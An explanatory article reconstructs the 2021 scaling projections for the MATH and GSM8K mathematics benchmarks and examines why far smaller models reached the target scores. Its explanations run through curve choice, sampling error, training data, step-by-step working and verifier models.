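# Did the 2021 scaling projections for maths word problems hold up, and what do they show about forecasting AI capability?

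## How a benchmark score is projected from model size

A scaling projection is an estimate of how large an AI model would have to be to reach a given score on a test. Researchers make one by testing models of several sizes, drawing a curve through the scores and extending it. Two 2021 papers did this for mathematics problems, using language models, which are AI systems that produce text. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) projected that a model would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to score 40% on competition problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) projected that a score of 80% on grade-school problems would take about 10^16 parameters. The largest model in either study had 175 billion, or 1.75 × 10^11.

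The projections were wrong about how large a model would need to be. Far smaller models passed both target scores, the first within about a year. But both projections were conditional. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of what would follow "if scaling trends continue", and called for new algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues described their own extrapolation as naive and used it to argue for a different method. Each figure estimated the size needed if researchers made models larger but kept their other 2021 methods, and researchers soon changed those methods.

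### Parameters, compute and loss

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters on a large amount of text to improve these predictions. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a model with 10^16 parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 8 × 10^28 operations. That is about 800 times 10^26, a level the largest training runs had probably passed by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

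Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to write or mark an exam. Researchers take a text held back from training, find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2.3, in the natural-logarithm units that Kaplan and colleagues used, corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in ten.

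A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, where training text was plentiful, loss followed a power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The improvement from each doubling is small but steady, since the same formula fitted models across a millionfold range of sizes.

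Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the scaling laws to hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero. Their formula for compute would also eventually predict a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. The two formulas begin to contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters, give or take an order of magnitude, and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point. The 2021 projections are for models four and twenty-three orders of magnitude larger than that. They also had no theory of why the laws held, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

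Part of their advice did not survive. They had concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and comparatively little on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and backed this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger ones after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula that came out of that work, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later re-examined, gives data (D) a term of its own:

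L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The correction complicates projections from model size, because two models with the same N can differ a good deal if one was trained on much more text. Both 2021 groups tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, count among the early models trained on too little text for their size.

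### The two benchmarks

Cobbe and colleagues built the grade-school set, GSM8K, from 8,500 problems by human writers, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times two dozen is eight dozen, or 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6 cookies each. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, except for those with serious errors, which they estimated at under 2%.

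MATH is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he could pick. He can pick two yellows in one way and two different colours in six ways, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to see that the problem splits into two cases.

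As a rough human comparison, six university students attempted 20 of the test problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who got 18 was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only mistakes were arithmetic slips. With so few students, and each problem worth five percentage points, these scores indicate little more than a range.

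On both benchmarks, the solve rate, or accuracy, is the share of problems whose final answer is correct. The reasoning isn't graded, so one slip at the end of a sound argument loses all credit for the problem, and a muddled argument can still get full credit if its final answer is right. The problems aren't multiple choice, so guessing earns very little.

A score also depends on whether the model is fine-tuned or few-shot prompted, even when its size stays the same. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of one task, here the training problems and their solutions, and it changes the model's parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and places a few solved examples in the model's input before the new question. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 3% on MATH with few-shot prompting and between 5% and 6% after fine-tuning.

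### From loss to score

Any forecast of capability from model size involves two steps, whether or not the forecaster treats them separately. The first is to predict loss from size, which is where the scaling laws apply. The second is to predict the score on a particular test from loss, and the evidence for this step is far weaker. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in ability.

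*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, the score was noisy, flat, sometimes falling, or stuck near the bottom until it suddenly rose. The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and one set of models, so it is not a general rate. Some tasks also showed different trends in different experiments. For example, scores on a multiple-choice test of common sense were erratic in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

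Training data accounts for some of this. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only when they have been trained on the same data, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues stress. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained one series of models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and another on general web text alone. GSM8K scores rose regularly with compute in the models trained on the mixture. The models trained on web text alone improved steadily on general questions but stayed at chance level on mathematics and code.

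Marking also weakens the link between scale and score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities on individual multiple-choice questions are turned into marks. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% once the correct answer was compared with the wrong options, and marking each question simply right or wrong weakened the link further. GSM8K and MATH are not multiple-choice, so the effect of wrong options does not apply to them. They pose a different difficulty, because the model must get several steps in a row right.

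Cobbe and colleagues pointed to this when they wrote of mathematics' "high sensitivity to individual mistakes": a solution that goes wrong early seldom recovers. Suppose a problem takes five steps, that each has the same chance of being right, and that one error ruins the answer. The chance of solving it is then the per-step accuracy multiplied by itself five times. At a per-step accuracy of 0.6 that comes to about 8%, at 0.9 to 59%, and at 0.98 to 90%. Longer problems exaggerate the effect and shorter ones soften it:

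| Accuracy on each step | Two-step problem | Five-step problem | Eight-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 90% | 85% |

A model that gets each step right 60% of the time would solve a five-step problem only about 8% of the time, and a researcher who saw only the final score could easily miss that the model gets most steps right. Real steps are not equally hard, and errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A benchmark that mixes short and long problems will also show a gentler rise than any single problem does. Still, a gradual rise in per-step accuracy can produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs fast, with no sudden change inside the model.

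### Straight lines and S-curves

Both 2021 groups skipped the loss and related the score directly to size. They assumed a log-linear trend:

score = a + b log10(N)

The constant b is the number of percentage points gained each time the model becomes ten times larger, and a sets the height of the line. Suppose a model with 10^9 parameters scores 20% and one with 10^10 scores 30%. Then b is 10 points, and the line reaches 80% at 10^15 parameters. It also reaches 110% at 10^18 and −10% at 10^6, because a straight line isn't limited to values between 0% and 100%.

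The usual remedy is the logistic formula, which bends the line into an S:

logit(score) = a + b log10(N), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The logit of s, a fraction between 0 and 1, ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the predicted score can approach 0% or 100% but never cross either. For the same invented pair of models, the logistic curve reaches 80% at about 1.4 × 10^14 parameters, a seventh of what the straight line requires. At scores nearer 100%, such as 95%, the logistic curve requires more parameters than the line.

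The choice of formula therefore changes the projected model size by less than one order of magnitude when scores are in the middle of the range, but near the floor it can outweigh every other factor. Suppose instead that the scores are 5% and then 7% after a tenfold increase in size. Starting from the smaller model, the straight line needs seventeen and a half tenfold increases to reach 40%, while the logistic curve needs about seven. Both formulas fit the two measured scores exactly, so a forecaster can't use those scores to choose between them, even though their projections differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

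A straight line of score against log10(N) is a reasonable starting point. The exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' law is so small that loss falls almost in proportion to log10(N) across a hundredfold range of sizes, and a score that rose steadily as loss fell would look log-linear too. The approximation gets worse over wider ranges. If the power law continued to hold, the twenty-fourth tenfold increase in size would lower the loss by less than a fiftieth as much as the first. A straight line may therefore underestimate the growth of a score that is just starting to rise from its minimum and overestimate what enormous models would add, and it is hard to say in advance which error will be larger.

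Forecasters can instead work in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then score from loss, using either a line or an S-curve for the second step. Krajewski and colleagues found that errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score, and they got better results from a formula that predicts score directly from compute and keeps it between 0 and 1. They proposed this formula only for models built to the same recipe and trained on the same mixture of data.

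The same restriction applies to the log-linear and logistic formulas, where only N varies. The values of a and b depend on the training text, the fine-tuning and the form of the prompt, so a change to any of these calls for a new fit. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, a jump that no increase in N had produced.

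## The MATH projection: 10^35 parameters for 40 percent

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in size. Hendrycks and colleagues had one such series, made up of four versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each version on AMPS, a large collection of mathematics exercises they had assembled, and then fine-tuned it on MATH. They also tested the much larger GPT-3, but only through OpenAI's online interface, which didn't allow training on a dataset as large as AMPS or fine-tuning of any version larger than the one they believed had 13 billion parameters.

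| Model | Parameters | Preparation | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot prompting | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot prompting | 5.2% |

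These are the scores in their published table. Their text gives the fine-tuned GPT-3 model 5.2% instead of 5.6%.

Model size explains very little of the variation in scores across the two families. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored slightly below a GPT-2 model with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Within the GPT-2 series, however, scores rise slowly with size, and the projection is based on that rise.

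### From 1.5 points to 10^35

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a log-linear trend, and a straight line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models reproduces their figure. The larger model has 15 times as many parameters and scores 1.5 points more, so the gain from each tenfold increase in size is:

b = (6.9 − 5.4) / log10(15) = 1.5 / 1.176 ≈ 1.28 points

Going from 6.9% to 40% requires a gain of 33.1 points. At 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that takes about 26 tenfold increases, which would bring a model with 1.5 × 10^9 parameters to about 10^35.

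Nobody could build a model with 10^35 parameters. At six operations per parameter, training it on a single token would take 6 × 10^35 operations. That is about six billion times 10^26, a total that the largest training runs had probably passed by early 2026.

The figure is also very sensitive to choices that the data can't settle. Here are some other ways to draw the curve:

| Scores used | Curve | Parameters needed for 40% |
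|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion | straight line | about 10^35 |
| GPT-2, all four sizes | straight line, least squares | about 10^36.4 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 and 1.5 billion | straight line | about 10^42 |
| GPT-3 few-shot, 13 and 175 billion | straight line | about 10^29 |
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion | logistic curve | about 10^19 |

Using all four GPT-2 models changes the projected parameter count by about one order of magnitude, while leaving out the smallest raises it by seven. The logistic curve passes through the same two scores as the original line but reaches 40% with sixteen orders of magnitude fewer parameters, because the rise from 5.4% to 6.9% falls on the early part of the curve, where the slope is still increasing.

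The projection is also sensitive to chance. Of the 5,000 test problems, the smallest model solved about 270 and the largest about 345. If the two scores had independent sampling errors, the 1.5-point difference between them would have a standard error of about half a point. Increasing or decreasing the difference by that much changes the straight-line projection to about 10^29 or 10^47 parameters, respectively. The real error is probably smaller because both models faced the same problems, but a difference of about 75 problems is still a weak basis for extending a line by 26 orders of magnitude.

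The projection also varies by subject. In prealgebra, the score rose from 5.2% to 8.3% between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, and a straight line through those scores reaches 40% at about 10^21 parameters. In number theory and intermediate algebra, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, so the same method projects that no model, however large, would reach 40%.

Even a model with 10^19 parameters would be more than fifty million times the size of GPT-3, so someone who preferred the logistic curve in 2021 would still have concluded that building larger models of the same kind was an impractical way to reach 40%.

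It is more useful to check the curves at a size that people have built. At 540 billion parameters, the straight line gives about 10% and the logistic curve about 12%. Google's Minerva, a model of that size, scored 50.3% in June 2022. Both curves are far too low, so the projection failed less than three orders of magnitude beyond its data. The choice of curve hardly mattered at that size, since the two differ by less than two points there, although they reach 40% at vastly different sizes. Minerva differed from GPT-2 in much more than size, and the conditions of the 2021 test left much room for other changes.

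### Answers without working

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 models on an equal mix of final answers alone and full step-by-step solutions. In the main test, however, the models had to give the final answer immediately, without working through the problem first. For few-shot prompting, they gave GPT-3 eight example problems with correct answers but left out the worked solutions to save space. They also limited its output to 20 tokens, which is enough for an answer such as 2/3 but not for the working that a competition problem usually needs.

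A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If the first token has to be part of the answer, all the reasoning must fit into the computation that comes before it. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets more computation and can read its earlier results back from the text. Hendrycks and colleagues called these written steps "scratch space" and suggested that a few passes through the network might not be enough for difficult problems.

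They then tested the idea by having the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write a full solution before its answer, and its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. That drop was larger than the gain from a fifteenfold increase in model size. They suspected that an early mistake led to more mistakes in the text that followed.

Some of the solutions show how unreliable the steps were. One problem was to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b), given that a > b > 0 and ab = 8. The model misapplied a standard inequality and made further invalid steps, but still arrived at the correct answer, 8. For another problem, about the volume traced out by a rotating triangle, it produced a meaningless fraction.

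Correct steps also helped small models less than one might expect. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the 0.7-billion-parameter model part of the correct solution and asked it to finish. Even when given everything except the final answer, it got only about 40% right. Many of the solutions make the answer obvious just before stating it, though some don't. In 2021 this was decent evidence that models of this size could make little use of written reasoning, whether their own or a person's.

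The evidence is a much weaker guide to larger models. Written steps give a model more computation but also more chances to make a mistake. When accuracy per step is low, the mistakes outweigh the benefit of the extra computation. As accuracy rises, the benefit can become larger than the harm, so a technique that hurts a small model may help a large one. A test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't show at what point this happens. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed for such a change, writing that scratch space could in principle raise accuracy once models became more reliable and their own steps no longer led them into errors.

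The straight-line projection doesn't account for this. It extends scores from models that answered immediately, so the hypothetical model with 10^35 parameters also answers immediately. If a larger model could use written steps well, its score would jump above the line, even if the trend for immediate answers stayed the same.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the form of a question can matter when a model's size stays fixed. In the C-Test, the task is to give the next item in a sequence, such as g after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did very badly on sequences of letters. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, the same model solved about 40% of the hardest sequences, compared with around 20% for the average person.

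### What the right training data was worth

AMPS was another sign that model size was only one of the things that mattered. Large models train mostly on general text, only a small part of which is mathematics. To fill the gap, Hendrycks and colleagues collected over 100,000 problems with full solutions from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and generated about 5 million more with 100 scripts in Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics. The exercises range from basic addition to multivariable calculus. At 23 gigabytes, AMPS was larger than the text used to train BERT, a language model from 2018.

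A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on AMPS and fine-tuning on MATH. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that training on AMPS helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters.

That number is uncertain. It uses the 5.2% their text gives for the larger model; with the 5.6% from their table, the small model comes out slightly behind. The larger model may also have been smaller than they thought. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models behind its interface, so the open research group EleutherAI estimated them by comparing the models' scores on standard language tests with those in the GPT-3 paper. In EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes*, Curie, the model fine-tuned here, matches the GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters much better than the one with 13 billion. On that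 estimate, the factor is about 67. The GPT-2 models also read numbers one digit at a time, which may have helped them with arithmetic, so AMPS may not account for all of the gain. An early version of the paper equated the benefit of AMPS with only a fifteenfold increase in model size.

Even the lowest of these factors is more than 10, and it came from a dataset that a small university group built. Not all extra data helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum to AMPS, the 0.3-billion-parameter model scored 6.0%, compared with 6.2% from AMPS alone.

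These factors are so large partly because the curve is so flat. If a tenfold increase in size adds only 1.28 points, then any other change that adds 1.28 points is equivalent to a tenfold increase. For example, including step-by-step solutions in the fine-tuning data raised the largest GPT-2 model from 6.3% to 6.9%, which on the straight line equals the gain from tripling the model's size. A forecaster could have seen from the 2021 results that the flat curve, which made growth look hopeless, also meant that modest improvements in method could replace huge amounts of growth. It was harder to foresee that methods would soon add more than 30 points, since nothing in the paper had added more than a few.

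### What the claim did and did not say

The fairest defence of the projection is that it was conditional. It estimated how large a model would need to be to score 40% if researchers only made models larger, not when a model would reach that score. The required size was absurd, which implied that researchers would have to do something else. Minerva's success at 540 billion parameters doesn't refute that argument.

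Hendrycks and colleagues also identified much of what would change. They built specialised training data, showed that it helped, and described how written steps might one day help too. It would be unfair to read the paper as predicting that language models would remain unable to do mathematics.

But this defence is limited, because *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* also said that bigger versions of the models of the day would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future", and its conclusion called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva, which came about fifteen months later, was still a large model of the same general type, trained on more mathematical text and allowed to write out its working. Whether that counts as a breakthrough depends partly on the definition, but it was a smaller departure from existing practice than a reader of the 10^35 figure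 would have expected.

They also attributed the slow rise in scores to the problems themselves. They described most other text-based tasks as nearly solved by very large models, and concluded that MATH was "notably different". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that scores rose slowly with size for small models that had to answer without writing out their working. The difficulty came from both the problems and the test conditions, and their main comparison couldn't separate the two.

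The projection was therefore little help in predicting when a model would reach 40%, because the figure of 10^35 included no estimate of how quickly methods would improve. A conditional claim of this kind is useful for deciding whether to spend money on larger models or on better methods.

### The tasks that were supposed to be easy

Hendrycks and colleagues also made optimistic projections, which help show whether their mistake was simply pessimism. One was for LogiQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination, on which guessing scores 25%. The paper that introduced it, *LogiQA* (2020), reported an average human score of 86% and a best model score of 35.31%. Hendrycks and colleagues plotted the results of several sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and projected that models would reach human level "relatively soon" just by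 growing larger.

Models did reach about that level, but it took longer than "soon" suggests. In *GLoRE*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on a revised edition of the test, LogiQA 2.0. It scored 72.25% when given no solved examples. In results they added in 2025, QwQ-32B scored 85.70%, almost exactly the human average. So a model passed the supposedly impractical 40% on MATH about three years before these results showed one matching people on LogiQA. The two marks aren't equally demanding, since 40% on MATH was the score of the weakest of six students, but the 2021 paper would still have led readers to expect the opposite order.

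The projection was roughly right about future scores but wrong about how models would reach them. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3, and its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering.

Some of the apparent progress may come from models having seen the questions. Liu and colleagues built another test set from the 2022 civil service examinations, and GPT-4's score fell to 58.49% on it. QwQ-32B showed no such drop, scoring 86.30%, but the 2022 questions were no longer new by the time it was trained.

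By 2026 similar tests had become easy for the best models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that five of six leading models scored above 97% on more than 1,000 questions from the American law school admission test. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered without first reasoning through the questions, their scores fell by only 3 to 8 points, and most of the drop was in logical reasoning. This gives some support to the idea that better underlying models would solve such tasks.

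Scores on harder logic problems still depend heavily on the test conditions. *HyperLogic* (2026) describes a set of 100 Chinese puzzles with too many possible combinations for a model to work through without running code. No model scored above 16% when it had to answer directly. When the same models could write and run code, their scores rose by about 17 to 40 percentage points, with Claude Opus 5 going from 15.6% to 55.7%. A curve fitted to the direct-answer scores would not have predicted any of this gain.

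In the conference version of the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues made the other optimistic projection, that HumanEval should be solved "in a few orders of magnitude" if scaling continued. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems, each counted as solved if the model's program passes a set of automatic tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with Codex, a series of GPT models fine-tuned on public code. With one attempt at each problem, Codex solved 13.2% at 300 million parameters and 28.8% at 12 billion.

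These data were much better suited to extrapolation than the MATH results. The score rose by almost 10 points for each tenfold increase in model size, nearly eight times the slope on MATH. Chen and colleagues also had results from models as small as 12 million parameters and described the trend as an S-curve in the logarithm of size, a shape that the straight-line projection for MATH excluded.

Even so, "a few" was too optimistic. If a benchmark counts as solved at 95%, a straight line through the 300-million and 12-billion scores gets there at about 10^16.9 parameters, and a logistic curve at about 10^16.4. Both are more than six orders of magnitude beyond the largest Codex model. The remark makes more sense for a looser measure that gives a model 100 attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any of them works. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the 12-billion-parameter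 model at 72.31% on that measure, and a straight line reaches 95% with only about one more tenfold increase in parameters.

The leading models did solve HumanEval. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, reports scores of 95% or more in 2024–2025 and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the problems. By then OpenAI had also used small models trained by the same method as GPT-4 to forecast its results on part of the set. But size was again a poor guide to scores when training methods differed. In 2023 a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, fine-tuned by the company Phind, scored 69.5% with one attempt per problem, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*. A model on the logistic curve through the Codex scores would have needed about 8 trillion parameters to match that result, more than 200 times as many.

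In a starker example from the original Codex experiment, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that had not been fine-tuned on code solved none of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. Anyone who plotted only the general-purpose GPT models would have drawn a flat line near zero and concluded that HumanEval was further out of reach than MATH.

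## The GSM8K projection: 10^16 parameters, or a hundred times more data, for 80 percent

The GSM8K projection was based on much better data than the MATH projection. Cobbe and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could fine-tune GPT-3 models of 3, 6, 12 and 175 billion parameters in the same way. The models' scores on grade-school problems were well above zero and rose clearly with size.

Each model trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems and their written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues repeated this with training sets of several sizes, up to the full 7,500 problems, and averaged the results of three runs. At test time, each model had one attempt at each problem, at a temperature of zero, so it always produced the most probable token.

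The models also had a calculator. The training solutions contained calculations in a special format, and when a model began a calculation in that format during the test, a program worked out the result and inserted it. The models still had to generate the right calculations. Bugs in the calculator lowered the published scores slightly, by less than 1% in most experiments.

### Rebuilding the 10^16 figure

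Assuming a log-linear trend, Cobbe and colleagues wrote, they could "naively extrapolate" to a model with 10^16 parameters for a score of 80% with the full training set. They published most of their scores only as points on a graph, so any reconstruction is approximate. Their text gives 20.6% for the 6-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, later papers give figures between 33% and 35%. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, list 34%, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, list 35%. With the lowest of these readings, the gain from each tenfold increase in size is:

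b = (33 − 20.6) / log10(175/6) = 12.4 / 1.465 ≈ 8.5 points

Going from 33% to 80% requires another 47 points, or about five and a half tenfold increases, which leads from 1.75 × 10^11 parameters to about 10^16.8. The other readings bring the line closer to the published figure:

| Score of the 175-billion-parameter model | Straight line reaches 80% at | Logistic curve reaches 80% at |
|---|---|---|
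| 33% | 10^16.8 | 10^16.0 |
| 34% | 10^16.3 | 10^15.6 |
| 35% | 10^15.8 | 10^15.3 |

The six figures differ by at most about one and a half orders of magnitude. Because the scores are well above zero, the choice of curve matters much less than it did for MATH.

Sampling error also leaves a far narrower range for this projection than for the MATH one. With about 1,000 test problems, the 12.4-point difference between the two models would have a standard error of about two points if their sampling errors were independent. Raising or lowering the difference by that much gives projections from about 10^16 to 10^18 parameters.

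So neither a badly chosen curve nor noisy scores can explain why the GSM8K projection missed by several orders of magnitude. It was a reasonable estimate of how larger fine-tuned GPT-3 models would perform.

### A hundred times more data

Cobbe and colleagues also considered training the same 175-billion-parameter model on more problems. This was harder to extrapolate because the scores did not appear to rise linearly with the logarithm of the training set's size. They judged, without giving a fitted estimate, that reaching 80% would probably take at least 100 times as much training data, or 750,000 problems. If a hundredfold increase were exactly enough, each doubling of the data would have to add about 7 points on average.

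Writing that many problems by hand would have been expensive. Freelance workers wrote the GSM8K problems, and other workers solved them again to check the answers. The group then repaired or discarded every problem on which the answers disagreed. Yuan and colleagues point out that a well-educated student can easily solve hundreds of such problems a day but would struggle to invent varied new ones.

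They also fine-tuned later models, LLaMA and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on fractions of the GSM8K training set, from one thirty-second to the whole, to test how much the data helped. Between an eighth and the whole, scores did rise in a straight line with each doubling of the data. But better models gained less from a doubling, so an estimate of how much data a task needs applies only to the model used to make it.

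The assumption that people would have to write the problems did not last either. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate 12.3 million problems with solutions, more than 1,600 times the original training set. They trained a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models on them, which together scored 81.5%. This result doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done with 750,000 human-written problems, but it made that question much less important.

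### The models already wrote out their steps

Cobbe and colleagues' models wrote full solutions before answering, so the GSM8K miss can't be blamed on having to answer immediately, as models did in the main MATH test. When the group trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. On the straight line above, regaining those 15.4 points through size alone would take a model about 66 times larger.

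Writing out the steps had lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's accuracy on MATH. But the GSM8K model was four times larger, had far easier problems to solve, and could use a calculator, so each of its steps was probably more reliable.

The 10^16 figure therefore already included the benefit of written reasoning, at least in the form that fine-tuning on 7,500 solutions could teach. Written steps were also not enough without a capable model. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 8.7% when prompted to reason step by step without fine-tuning.

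### Many attempts and a judge

Cobbe and colleagues thought that even moderate scores on MATH would take an "exorbitant" number of parameters if researchers relied only on models that generate an answer and stop. Since one mistake usually ruins a solution, they let the model make many attempts and trained another model, the verifier, to choose between them. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems for two epochs.
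2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution correct or incorrect according to its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions, about 750,000 in all, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 solutions, and return the one to which the verifier gives the highest score.

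Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for two epochs rather than twenty because the method depends on varied attempts. With longer training, a model's single best answer kept improving, but its 100 attempts became more alike, and the chance that at least one was right fell. For the same reason, they sampled the attempts at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the generator sometimes choose a less probable token.

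In one of the paper's examples, a kennel has three German shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. The correct answer for a week's food is 147 kilograms. The fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answered 56, because it counted only one dog of each breed. With a verifier to choose among 100 attempts, both the 6-billion-parameter and the 175-billion-parameter generators solved it. Verifiers failed on other problems, including a simple one about the total weight of five schoolbooks.

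The second step labels a solution correct if it reaches the right number, even through bad reasoning, so a verifier might learn to approve bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested this by having people mark the individual steps of GSM8K solutions. A verifier trained only on final answers agreed with the human marks 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be particular to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

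### What the verifier was worth

With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues described the improvement as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

The largest model benefited even more. Its score rose from about 33% to 55%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues and others quote. On the fine-tuning line, a model would need nearly 400 times as many parameters to make that gain, or over 100 times as many if the starting score was 35%. In OpenAI's comparison, a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset, and the system scored 55% on the same problems.

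The same naive extrapolation can be applied to the paper's two verifier results. If the smaller model scored about 34%, just above the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, the line rises by about 14 points for each tenfold increase in size and reaches 80% at about 10^13 parameters, a thousandth of the headline figure. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, and the largest model's score comes from a single run. But anyone could have made it in October 2021, and the 10^16 figure was a projection for the baseline, which the paper had already beaten.

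The 30-fold figure compares parameter counts, not the computation needed to get an answer. Writing 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 times as many operations as writing one of similar length with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and having an equally large verifier read them all roughly doubles that. The method therefore allows a smaller model but needs more computation for each answer. It still needs far less than a model with 10^16 parameters, which would take about 57,000 times as many operations as GPT-3 to write a single answer.

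With small training sets, verifiers gave no benefit over ordinary fine-tuning, probably because they memorised the right answers instead of learning what good reasoning looks like. The benefit appeared only as the training set grew, and the 175-billion-parameter model showed it with less data than the smaller model. A group that had tried verifiers on a few hundred problems might reasonably have given up on them.

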